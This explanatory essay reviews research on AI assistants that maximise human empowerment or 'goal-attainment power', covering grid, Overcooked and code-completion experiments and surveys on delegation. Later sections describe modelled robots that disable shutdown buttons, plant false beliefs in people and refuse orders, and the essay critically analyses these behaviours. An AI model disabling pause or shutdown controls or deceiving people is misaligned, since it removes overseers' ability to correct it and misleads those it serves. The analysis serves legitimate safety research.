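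Myers and colleagues first tried the method on harder versions of the grid with blocks. With two blocks it did about as well as the 2020 method, though it took longer to learn. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than the 2020 method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. A version that didn't look ahead, and took whichever action was most empowering at that moment, did far worse than the full method, which makes sense if freeing someone takes several moves.

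They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play stood in for the human and prepared the dishes, while the assistant moved ingredients and plates. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
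| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen, 21% to 40% above an assistant that acted at random. This is a real improvement, but the assistant that tried to infer the human's reward was a weak baseline. In the Cramped Room, it scored far below the random assistant. The results therefore provide little evidence of how empowerment would compare with a good system for inferring goals.

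In one Coordination Ring episode, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own, even though finishing another pot that was nearly full looked like a quicker way to a meal. The human's onion has more effect on what happens next if the assistant adds to the same pot, so the objective favoured following the human's lead.

That suits somebody who wants to cook with a helper, but not somebody who wants to hand over the cooking. If the human stands still at every step, the reward is zero whatever the assistant does, as it was with the diner who always says "you choose". Myers and colleagues didn't test a passive human or try the method on real people.

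### A key, a door and a bystander

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built a robot based on an early version of goal-attainment power. On their grid, a locked door that a person couldn't open blocked the way to the square they wanted to reach. The robot wasn't given the person's goal, so it treated every open square as a possible one.

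The robot first learned a model of how the person would try to reach each square, assuming the person cautiously expected the least helpful thing the robot might still do. It then learned its own behaviour from a reward that rose with the number of squares this modelled person could reliably reach.

Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points. Each time, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way so that the person could walk through. They gave the robot no separate reward for picking up the key. It learned the earlier steps because they led to opening the door, which gave the person access to a new region and produced the largest increase in the person's power.

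The robot did everything the person couldn't do and left the walking to them. Someone who wanted the whole job done would have got most of what they wanted. The robot didn't choose to clear the path rather than carry the person, because carrying isn't among the actions Heitzig and Potham describe, which are walking, picking up a key and unlocking a door. It also had to move aside, since standing in the doorway would have blocked the person again. Five successes in one layout show only that the robot learns this sequence reliably there. The 2026 successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develops the theory and leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

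The objective can cover many people at once, but in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that empowers only its user and ignores a bystander in the same space. On their grids, the user and bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else, while the assistant moves boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

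The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues count any drop, so these figures measure how often the bystander lost empowerment but not how much. The assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

Delegation could make such losses harder to notice. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to organise their own work. Having handed over the calendar, the manager might never find out that no rooms were left, which they might have seen if they had booked the rooms personally.

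### Code completion that stops at a decision

In 2025 Ellis and colleagues extended empowerment-based assistance from grids and games to programming. Their assistant suggests the next piece of code while a person writes. It is meant to stop where the person has a real decision to make, so the designer needs a rule for where each suggestion should end.

They prepared the training examples as follows:

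1. Take a program and cut it at a random point. Ellis and colleagues used attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems. The language model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote them in place of human authors, and nobody removed the ones that didn't work.
2. Take the next token (a word or fragment of a word) after the cut, and have a language model estimate how likely it was. The model sees the code before the cut but not the problem that the program is meant to solve.
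3. Convert that probability into bits of surprise. A token with probability $p$ contributes $-\log_2 p$, so a certain token adds nothing and one with a 50% chance adds one bit.
4. Repeat for the tokens that follow, adding up the surprise, and stop before the total reaches a threshold $\eta$.
5. Train the assistant to produce exactly that stretch of text when it sees the code before the cut.

If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code before the cut and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability estimate, the length of the suggestion is

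$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}.$$

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.6 and 0.1. Their total surprisal (negative log probability) is 0.22 bits after three tokens, 0.96 after four and 4.28 after five. The suggestion ends after three tokens with the threshold of 0.32 that Ellis and colleagues used in simulations, and after four tokens with the threshold of 4 that they used with real people.

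A threshold of 0.32 keeps a stretch of text only if the model gave the whole stretch at least an 80% chance, while a much less cautious threshold of 4 keeps any stretch above about 6%. A stretch can have a probability that low even when each token is likely, since ten tokens that are each 76% likely have a joint probability of about 6%. For the same reason, the assistant may stop where there is no decision to make. If every token is 90% likely, the surprise reaches about four bits after 26 tokens, even if none of them involved a real choice.

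The rule only selects the training examples. When somebody uses the assistant, it relies on what it has learned about where such stretches end and doesn't calculate a threshold.

#### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant on 554 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A larger language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens itself.

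With Gemma-3-27B-it as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the empowerment-based assistant, the finished program passed every test on 17.6% of problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. When Qwen3-8B assisted the same Llama programmer, the advantage was smaller, at 21.8% against 19.8%, and within the margin of error.

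Some alternatives also gave short suggestions, including the untrained model with a limit of ten tokens and models trained on stretches of fixed or random length. Brevity alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and choosing where to stop seems to help. The empowerment-based assistant also did best on a measure that counts the effort of reading and typing.

The programmer's acceptance rate was a poor guide to how many problems it solved. Llama-3.3-70B, simulating the programmer, accepted 53.7% of the untrained Llama assistant's ten-token suggestions and only 31.7% of the empowerment version's suggestions, but solved 28.2% of problems with the empowerment version and 15.6% with the untrained one. The simulated programmer was also instructed not to reject suggestions for being minor or short, as real programmers can.

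#### Results with real programmers

Eighteen people took part in the user study. Each worked on one of two small Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One had the empowerment training, and the other did not and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

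| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred the empowerment assistant, a statistically significant result. Eleven also found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. Ellis and colleagues show recorded examples in which the untrained assistant wrongly guessed what the user wanted and the user had to delete its suggestions.

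People preferred the empowerment assistant even though it did less of their work. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the other. The empowerment assistant also showed people only about 9,000 characters of suggestions, compared with 27,000. They may have liked keeping the decisions for themselves, or they may just have disliked the clutter. The study can't separate these explanations, because the two assistants differed in the number and length of their suggestions as well as in where they stopped.

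The participants were also unlikely to delegate. After 25 minutes with a problem, most of them probably had a plan and wanted help typing it out. They could not ask for the finished program. Even a person who accepted every suggestion would have had to keep contributing, because in Ellis and colleagues' model of the task, the programmer adds some text after each suggestion.

### Is a predictable step an unimportant one?

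Text that Ellis and colleagues' rule treats as predictable can matter a lot to the person. In one of the user study's two problems, a player walks across a grid whose rows and columns are numbered from 1, whereas Python normally counts from 0. A model given the code but not the problem would probably rate a line that counts from 0 as highly predictable, even though that line could make the program wrong.

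Uncertain choices can be trivial, too. A programmer might call a variable "row", "r" or "y". If all three are equally likely, the choice adds about 1.6 bits of surprise, which is enough to end a suggestion at the stricter threshold even though the programmer may not care which name is used.

With code suggestions, these mistakes usually do little harm, because the person sees the text before accepting it. Ellis and colleagues go further and propose agents that recognise when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. Suppose somebody has approved the same supplier's invoice every month for years. An agent built on this principle would start paying the invoices automatically, because the person's approval is almost certain. But the person may be checking each invoice to catch the rare one that is wrong. If the agent used a single threshold for surprise, it would apply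 the same test to a payment as to a closing bracket in code. It would have to consider how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely the mistake is.

The rule also has the assistant do the easy parts of the work and hand back the hard ones, which many people who delegate wouldn't want. Someone who enjoys routine coding but has no opinion about which database to use would prefer the opposite. So would a tired person who wants to stop making decisions for the day.

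The tests were also much smaller than the jobs people give AI as of late 2026, when coding agents routinely handle whole tasks. Ellis and colleagues used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on short competitive programming problems, and they note that real code often differs in style and difficulty. They also mention a study by Song and colleagues, which found that effective empowerment in web-using agents closely tracks the agents' success. But that study measured the agent's own influence over its surroundings, which can be high even when the user has no influence.

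The stopping rule would create a new problem for an agent given a whole task. A code completer can stop after every few words because the programmer is there to keep typing. If an agent stopped whenever the next step became uncertain, a user who had handed over the task and left would return to find it waiting at the first uncertain step.

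## Does giving an order count as keeping control?

In the kitchen example, a person who ordered dinner kept as much control over the dish as one who cooked it. An assistant that maximises human control could therefore take on whole tasks, as long as it counts orders as actions and has a reason to carry them out. Heitzig and Potham have developed this idea furthest, in their 2025 paper and its August 2026 successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They define a measure of human power and argue that a robot trying to increase it will end up following instructions, even though it isn't told to obey.

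### Counting the goals a person can reach

The measure starts from a single possible goal, such as having soup on the table. A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world, namely those in which the person has what they wanted. In state $s$, the person's capability for that goal is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without reaching } g \\ \gamma_h \, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

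Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might happen next if the person acts as someone who wanted $g$ would. The number $\gamma_h$, between 0 and 1, makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.99 and soup is certain to arrive in three steps, the capability is 0.97.

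The robot doesn't need to know whether the person wants soup. It works out what would happen if they did, repeats this for every other goal on its list, and combines the answers into the person's goal-attainment power:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The logarithm converts the total into bits, so a person who can choose among $k$ certain outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with ordinary empowerment. A larger exponent $\zeta$ gives less weight to outcomes the person can't reliably bring about. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them, each with a capability of one half. If $\zeta$ were 1, the four halves would add up to 2, and the person would have one bit, the same as someone choosing between two certain outcomes. If $\zeta$ is 2, each half is squared to give a quarter, so the total is 1 and the person has zero bits.

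Heitzig and Potham want this result because they think a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two gambles. Their 2026 paper states this as the axiom that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. They prove that this and their other axioms imply the formula above, with $\zeta$ greater than 1. They favour $\zeta = 2$ partly for its symmetry. With that value, a person has $-\log_2 k$ bits if chance alone picks one of $k$ equally likely outcomes, and $\log_2 k$ bits if the person fully controls which one occurs. Their argument for the capability formula is looser, because the axioms allow a family of formulas and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

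The axiom is a judgement about what power is, and not everyone would share it. With $\zeta = 2$, ten goals that each have a 30% chance of success give $-0.15$ bits, slightly less than the 0 bits for a single certain goal. A robot using this measure would therefore choose to guarantee someone one goal over giving them a 30% chance at each of ten.

Unlike empowerment, the measure depends on what the person knows. Someone who speaks no Finnish and has to order from the Finnish-only robot gets the dish they want a quarter of the time, so they score $-2$ bits, even though the channel's capacity is 2 bits. The measure also detects scrambled controls, which effective empowerment can miss. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, swapping the two goals that an interface delivers cuts the person's capability from 0.9 to zero.

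Like empowerment, goal-attainment power does not increase when the robot correctly guesses what the person wants. If the robot has already decided to make curry, the person's capability is 1 for curry and 0 for the other three dishes, so they have zero bits of power even if they want curry. If the robot takes orders and gets 90% of them right, they have about 1.7 bits.

### Why would a robot bind itself to obey?

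Heitzig and Potham illustrate the idea with a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them. The robot can do a task immediately, wait for the person to press one of two buttons whose functions it hasn't explained, or first make a *commitment*, a binding and visible restriction on its later behaviour. In their model, a commitment removes actions from the robot's later options, so the robot can't break it.

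The table shows the person's power with $\zeta = 2$, ignoring delay and assuming the person presses the right button whenever they know which it is.

| What the robot does | Capability for A | Capability for B | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A immediately | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to the buttons without explaining them | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Commits to A for button 1 and B for button 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

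The person has the most power when the robot commits to doing what they choose. Unlabelled buttons are worse than no buttons, because they make a predictable outcome unpredictable. A robot that maximised channel capacity would treat labelled and unlabelled buttons the same, since the choice of button determines the result in both cases.

The result changes if the person makes mistakes. If they press the right button with probability $c$, the commitment gives them $\log_2 2c^2$ bits, which is positive only if $c$ is above about 71%. Below that, the robot does better by its own measure if it does A without waiting for an order, even though it has no idea whether the person wants A.

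In the 2025 paper, the robot assumes that the person expects it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. The robot therefore follows instructions partly because they built this pessimism into its model of people. They also check that the two-button result still holds if the person instead thinks the robot's remaining options are equally likely. But someone who has used the robot for a month may already know what it does when they say "soup", so a formal promise would add little.

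*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* turns the example into a theorem about a robot and one perfectly rational person. The central step is to suppose that the robot commits to doing exactly what it was going to do anyway. The person then knows what the robot will do and can plan around it, so they can reach every goal at least as reliably as before.

The rest of the theorem doesn't hold up. It ranks committing to the robot's existing plan at least as high as committing to any other plan. But in the two-button case, a robot that has promised nothing does best by doing A, even though promising to do A leaves the person with zero bits and promising to respond to the buttons gives them one. The theorem also covers the person's long-term power, and there a better-informed person could be quicker to choose something that leaves them with few options later. The case for emergent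 obedience therefore rests more on examples like the buttons than on the general theorem.

A robot also can't explain everything it might do, so Heitzig and Potham imagine $k$ buttons, each of which the robot can label with one complete way of behaving. The robot would look for the $k$ behaviours that together serve the widest range of goals. They suggest approximating this by starting with $k$ random goals, finding the best behaviour for each, assigning every other goal to the button that serves it best, and repeating until the groups stop changing. The robot would thus design the set of orders that a person can give, and someone with an unusual goal would have to press the button that came closest.

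### How many options should it offer?

The same measure tells the robot how long a menu should be. In the model, every option leads to a different outcome that the person might want, and the person sometimes picks the wrong one. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably they choose. With $k$ options, they pick the one they want with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

All $k$ goals have this capability, so the person's power is

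$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

Adding an option increases the first term, but it also makes mistakes more likely, which lowers the second. The two effects balance at

$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives a menu of 19.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the wanted one | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 |
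| 10 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

Heitzig and Potham's robot limits how many options it offers, whereas a robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as possible. They present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but with the menu that is best by the robot's objective, the person gets what they want only 53% of the time. They would succeed far more often with four options.

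A person who is better at choosing doesn't succeed much more often, because the robot offers them a longer menu. At $\beta = 5$ the best menu has 147 options, and the person picks the right one about half the time. A designer who cared more about reliability could raise $\zeta$ to 3, which for $\beta = 3$ shortens the menu to about ten options and raises the success rate to 69%.

The formula includes the mistakes people make when they choose, but not the time and effort of deciding. Someone who finds long menus exhausting but rarely picks the wrong item will therefore get a long menu. If $\beta$ is below about 0.88, the person would pick correctly from two options less than 71% of the time, and the best menu has a single item, so the robot makes the decision itself. Whether the robot takes over depends on how badly the person chooses, not on whether they would rather not choose.

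Heitzig and Potham also let $\beta$ vary with the situation. This gives the robot a reason to steer towards situations in which people choose well, perhaps by waiting until somebody has slept before presenting a difficult choice. Waiting would help a tired person choose better, but they would still have to make the decision themselves.

### How often should it check?

People also give orders by mistake. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and has a 10% chance of saying the wrong one each time they give an order or answer a question. The robot decides in advance to collect $k$ answers, including the original order. It acts only if all $k$ agree, and otherwise it starts again.

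Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of an error. All $k$ answers are right with probability $p_k = (1-\epsilon)^k$ and all are wrong with probability $\epsilon^k$. The remaining probability, $q_k = 1 - p_k - \epsilon^k$, is the chance that the answers conflict and the process restarts. Adding up the discounted chances of success over all possible rounds gives the capability for each task:

$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k \, p_k}{1 - \gamma_h^k \, q_k}$$

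This is the formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The 2025 version leaves out $\gamma_h^k$ in the numerator, so it includes the time lost in failed rounds but not the time taken by the successful one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the recommended amount of checking differs between the two versions.

| Answers required ($k$) | Confirmations | Chance of the right task in the end | Capability, 2026 formula | Capability, 2025 formula |
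|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1 | 98.8% | **0.964** | 0.984 |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.958 | **0.988** |
| 4 | 3 | 99.98% | 0.941 | 0.980 |

The 2026 robot asks for confirmation once, and the 2025 robot asks twice. The newer formula is more sensible, because a person who gets the right result still had to wait for it. The first confirmation cuts the chance of ending up with the wrong task from 10% to 1.2%. A second cuts it to about 0.1%, but that gain is too small to justify the extra delay.

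A higher error rate doesn't always make more confirmations worthwhile, because the person can also make a mistake when confirming. With the 2026 formula and the same discount, the best number of confirmations is zero at an error rate of 0.5%, one at 10%, two at 40%, and zero again at 49%, where the answers are barely more reliable than coin tosses.

The answer also depends on how much a person minds being asked. With a discount of 0.99, each extra step reduces the value of the result by only 1%. If each step reduced it by more than about 6%, a robot should immediately obey a person who makes errors 10% of the time. A 6% reduction doesn't seem high for someone who wants a birthday card chosen without any further questions.

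These figures assume that the robot's objective counts only the person's current power. If it also counts their later power, the incentive to delay returns, and the 2025 paper predicts more confirmations. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey eventually, since a person whose orders never took effect would lack the power to reach those goals.

All three results are calculations on small models, and real people might respond quite differently to menus and repeated questions. Heitzig and Potham say that testing the objective on human subjects is crucially needed, but they haven't done it yet. Their only experiment so far is the simulation with the key and the locked door.

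### What does the robot do with "decide for me"?

An order works in this scheme because it names a goal, which is a set of states. "Make soup" names the states with soup on the table, and "anything hot" names a broader goal, the states with any hot dinner. The robot can promise to react to either phrase, and having both available gives the person more power.

"Decide for me" doesn't specify a set of states. The person presumably wants a dish they will like, but the robot has no beliefs about which one that is. It can still rank the dishes by how much power the person would have afterwards, which might favour a stew that provides leftovers for tomorrow. If every dish leaves the person with the same power, the robot has no reason to prefer one to another, and it could make a dish the person hates every night.

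A designer could try to fix this by including the person's satisfaction in the description of each state. "I enjoy my dinner" would then be a goal the robot could help the person achieve. But the robot would need to predict what the person enjoys, which is very close to the personal knowledge that Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid using. They want to derive the list of possible goals from general knowledge of what people might want, such as a language model has, so that the robot doesn't need data about any particular person's goals.

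The wish to be left alone is easier to include. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a goal such as "never enter the room" concerns a whole course of events, but becomes a set of states if each state records what led to it. "Dinner arrives and nobody asks me anything" can therefore be a goal. Suppose a robot reliably serves any of four dishes. If it also promises to cook without further questions when told "you choose", the person can reach five goals instead of four, and their power rises from 2 bits to 2.32. This gives the robot a reason to offer delegation, even though it still can't tell which dish the person would like.

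That depends on someone having put the wish on the list. The list also affects how the robot treats ordinary goals. If it contains forty kinds of curry and one soup, a robot that adds up capabilities will work much harder to keep curry available than soup. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the robot would then have to count differences that nobody cares about, which is why the empowerment-maximising robot preferred a board of useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising goal-attainment power can also exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that the measure is a safe objective on its own.

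### Adding beliefs about what the person wants

In the conclusion to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course between empowerment and goal inference. The robot would start out ignorant of the person's goals and update its beliefs as it watched them. It would then weight each goal by its current probability $p_t(g)$, instead of counting them all equally:

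$$I_t(s) = \log_2 \sum_g p_t(g) \, C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If the robot never learns, the weights stay equal and it ranks situations just as before. If it learns quickly and never forgets, nearly all the weight ends up on one goal, and it behaves like an assistant that has inferred what the person wants. A designer could choose any point in between by setting how fast the robot learns and forgets. Forgetting matters because people's goals can change, as when someone who wanted curry all winter no longer wants it in June.

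Suppose the kitchen robot gets 90% of orders right. Taking an order then gives every dish a capability of 0.9, and with $\zeta = 2$ the weighted total is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the robot cooks its best guess without asking, the total is the probability that the guess is right. So with no discount for delay, it should wait for an order until it is more than 81% sure of its guess, and then start cooking. When someone says "you choose", it can use the same probabilities to pick a dish they will probably like.

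This is the most promising part of the proposal for anyone who wants to delegate, but Heitzig and Potham suggest it for future work and haven't analysed it. It brings back the risks of goal inference, including a wrong model of the person. The robot would also decide whether to ask or act based on how sure it is of the person's choice, when the person may care about something else. Someone may enjoy choosing dinner even if the robot could predict their choice, or be glad to have the robot choose even if it is only 40% sure what they would pick.

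An appendix to the 2026 paper describes another way to combine the two approaches. The robot could infer a person's goals and pursue them directly, but only through actions that aren't expected to lower people's long-term power below its present level. It could then cook the dinner it thinks the person wants, because one evening of not choosing has almost no lasting effect. But the rule could forbid the robot from helping with decisions that people make specifically to close off options. Heitzig and Potham also note that such a requirement may leave the robot with no permissible action.

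### When the robot has reasons not to obey

A robot with this objective obeys because obeying gives people power, so it may refuse an order that would reduce their power later. In an extreme case from the 2025 paper, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it would remove almost every other one. If the person can otherwise reach about 100 goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that they take it at each step is below about one in a million.

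Few people would object to that refusal, but the robot is comparing numbers of reachable goals, and it would do the same if someone asked for help with a religious vow or a move to a remote island. The robot also takes other people's power into account. With the weights chosen in the 2025 paper, no gain for one person can make up for taking away another's last choice between two options, so the robot wouldn't carry out an order whose only effects were to benefit the person who gave it and take away someone else's last choice.

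The robot may also have reason to mislead people. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or compete. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If only one competes, the competitor always succeeds and the other has a one-in-three chance. If both compete, each has a one-in-six chance. Anyone who expects the other to compete therefore does better by cooperating. If the robot convinces each person that the other will compete, both cooperate, which scores better than letting them know the truth.

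They propose penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. They also argue that such manipulation may not be undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power by their measure. That defence is weak, because they concede elsewhere that their measure will almost certainly miss important aspects of power. They give this as a reason for the robot to maximise the measure only softly, favouring high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. A person acting on a false belief that the robot planted has lost some control, even if they get what they wanted.

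Orders to stop are a special case because they determine whether the person can take back a delegated task. In the 2026 paper's model, the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Working buttons give the person more options but put the robot's help at risk. The robot usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently.

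The pause button is less secure if the robot is very useful or expects to be paused often. In one simulation, where the robot's help raises a person's power score from 90 to 100, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about once every eleven steps. A 2025 calculation assumes one press every hundred steps. There the robot disables both buttons only if its help raises the person's score from about 1 to 100. Someone who has handed over nearly everything and can no longer do much alone is close to that situation.

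Heitzig and Potham's remedy for dependence could also help here. They would have the robot assume that at every step it might break down and do nothing from then on. The assumed risk has to be large enough to matter within the period the robot plans for, which with a discount factor of 0.99 means more than 1% per step. At 1%, the robot would expect a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps. Most of the person's future power would then have to come from what they can do without the robot, so it would have a reason to teach them to cook or to leave the kitchen in a state they can use. Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the robot assume a small chance that it becomes corrupted and starts to minimise human power, which would discourage it from making everything depend on it.

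Neither paper tests these assumptions. If the failure assumption works as intended, the gap between what people can do with the robot and without it should stay small, and the robot would have less reason to disable the pause button. But the robot may also keep trying to teach cooking to someone who never wants to cook again.

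## When do people want to keep a decision, and when do they want to be rid of it?

Losing a decision counts as a loss to the person under both empowerment and goal-attainment power. Researchers have tested whether people see it that way. Some asked people which decisions they would hand over, and others charged people to keep a decision and recorded who paid.

### What people say they would hand over

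*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

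People wanted the AI to do the entire task in only 15.0% of ratings, and none of it in 16.0%. The table compares three areas with the whole survey. Its last column gives the average rating on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

| Area | AI should do none | AI should do all | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |
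| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% | 2.06 |

Communication averaged 2.37, close behind travel, and had the largest share of people who wanted to hand over everything (25.3%). Work, physical health and creative tasks all averaged just under 2. Personal finance had a typical average, but both extreme answers were more common there than in the survey as a whole, so an assistant set up for the average user would do more with some people's money than they want and less than others want.

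Wheeler and colleagues then estimated which other answers went with a wish to hand over more, adjusting for the area of life and people's backgrounds. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest link. Moving from the bottom to the top of the five-point trust scale went with a rise of about 1.9 points on the 0-to-4 scale. The same move went with a rise of only 0.3 on the scale for expected savings, and a fall of 0.3 on the scale for worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no difference once the model included the other answers.

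This suggests that people hold on to tasks mainly because they expect the AI to do them badly. Worry about lost fulfilment, which is closer to valuing the activity for its own sake, had a much weaker link with the answers. But a survey like this can't show what causes what. Someone who loves planning holidays might still say they keep the task because they don't trust an AI with it.

People who wanted the AI to do at least part of a task also described how the AI should do it. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that they often favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps some involvement or the final say. For appointment scheduling, for example, about 77% of the answers asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and one person wanted it to find suitable times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This is a revocable delegation,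 because the person hands over the search but can still stop the booking.

The survey gives only limited evidence that many people want the last word. Of 2,156 usable answers, 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve, choose or override. About a quarter asked the AI both to act and to help or work alongside them, but asking for help with a task doesn't necessarily mean asking for the last word. The question didn't mention approval, though, and some people may have taken it for granted.

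The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI, so the general public might want to hand over less. Of those surveyed, 62% had a positive attitude towards AI and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

In surveys, other groups were also more interested in sharing tasks than in giving them up. According to Wheeler and colleagues, a study by Shao and co-authors covered 844 tasks in 104 US professions and found that workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. Pride in the work could explain that gap, but workers may also have wanted to protect their jobs.

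An older survey seems to show even stronger resistance. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected 992 ratings of 100 tasks. Respondents could choose no AI, a human lead with AI assistance, an AI lead with human assistance, or full automation. They most often chose a human lead with AI assistance, and no task's average rating rounded to full automation.

That last result is less striking than it sounds, because few people rated each task. Lubars and Tan ran two versions of the survey, one about doing a task oneself and one about asking someone else to do it, and each version had only about five ratings per task. For five ratings to average high enough, at least three people had to choose full automation, and if only three did, the other two had to let the AI lead. People rarely agreed that much. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the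 agreement expected by chance, ratings of tasks that people imagined doing themselves scored 0.063. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the tasks that divided them most.

Trust was again the factor most closely linked to wanting automation. People wanted less automation for tasks that needed social skills or creativity. Whether they found a task fun or meaningful was only weakly linked to how much automation they wanted, and the link was no longer statistically significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons.

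### What would someone pay to decide?

People give up nothing when they say in a survey whether they want to make a decision themselves, and their answers don't separate the appeal of deciding from the hope of a better result. Economists have tried to isolate the *intrinsic value of deciding*, which is what a person would give up to make a decision personally even if the result were no better.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. People who bet on themselves might simply think they are better at quizzes, so the experiment had to measure what they believed as well as what they chose. The working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the main procedure:

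1. Participants look at ten logic questions from their own quiz and ten from their partner's, for 15 seconds each. They estimate the chance that each question will get a correct answer, under a payment rule designed to reward honest estimates.
2. They make ten choices between two bets. One pays $20 if they answer a particular question from their own quiz correctly, and the other pays $20 if their partner answers a particular question correctly. They see their earlier estimates but not the questions, so they can't revise their opinion.
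3. They take the quiz.

Someone who gives themselves a 50% chance and their partner a 55% chance expects to lose $1 on average (5% of $20) by betting on themselves instead of their partner. If participants had cared only about expected money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of choices, but they did so in 64.9%. Owens and colleagues calculate that the average participant would give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

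The estimate is a range because people's choices show only roughly where they would switch. Someone might bet on themselves when the chances are equal and on their partner when the partner's chances are 20 points higher. They could switch to their partner anywhere in between. Owens and colleagues got the higher figure by taking the midpoint, here a 10-point sacrifice. For the lower figure, they assumed that anyone who never sacrificed money had no premium.

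On the cautious assumption, most participants showed no measurable preference for control. Of the 69 whose choices fitted a consistent switching point, 45 would pay nothing, 18 would pay to keep control and six would pay to avoid it. Those 18 would pay about $3 each on a $20 bet, so a minority accounts for most of the average amount participants would pay for control. When the two chances of winning differed by more than 20 percentage points, nearly everybody chose the better bet.

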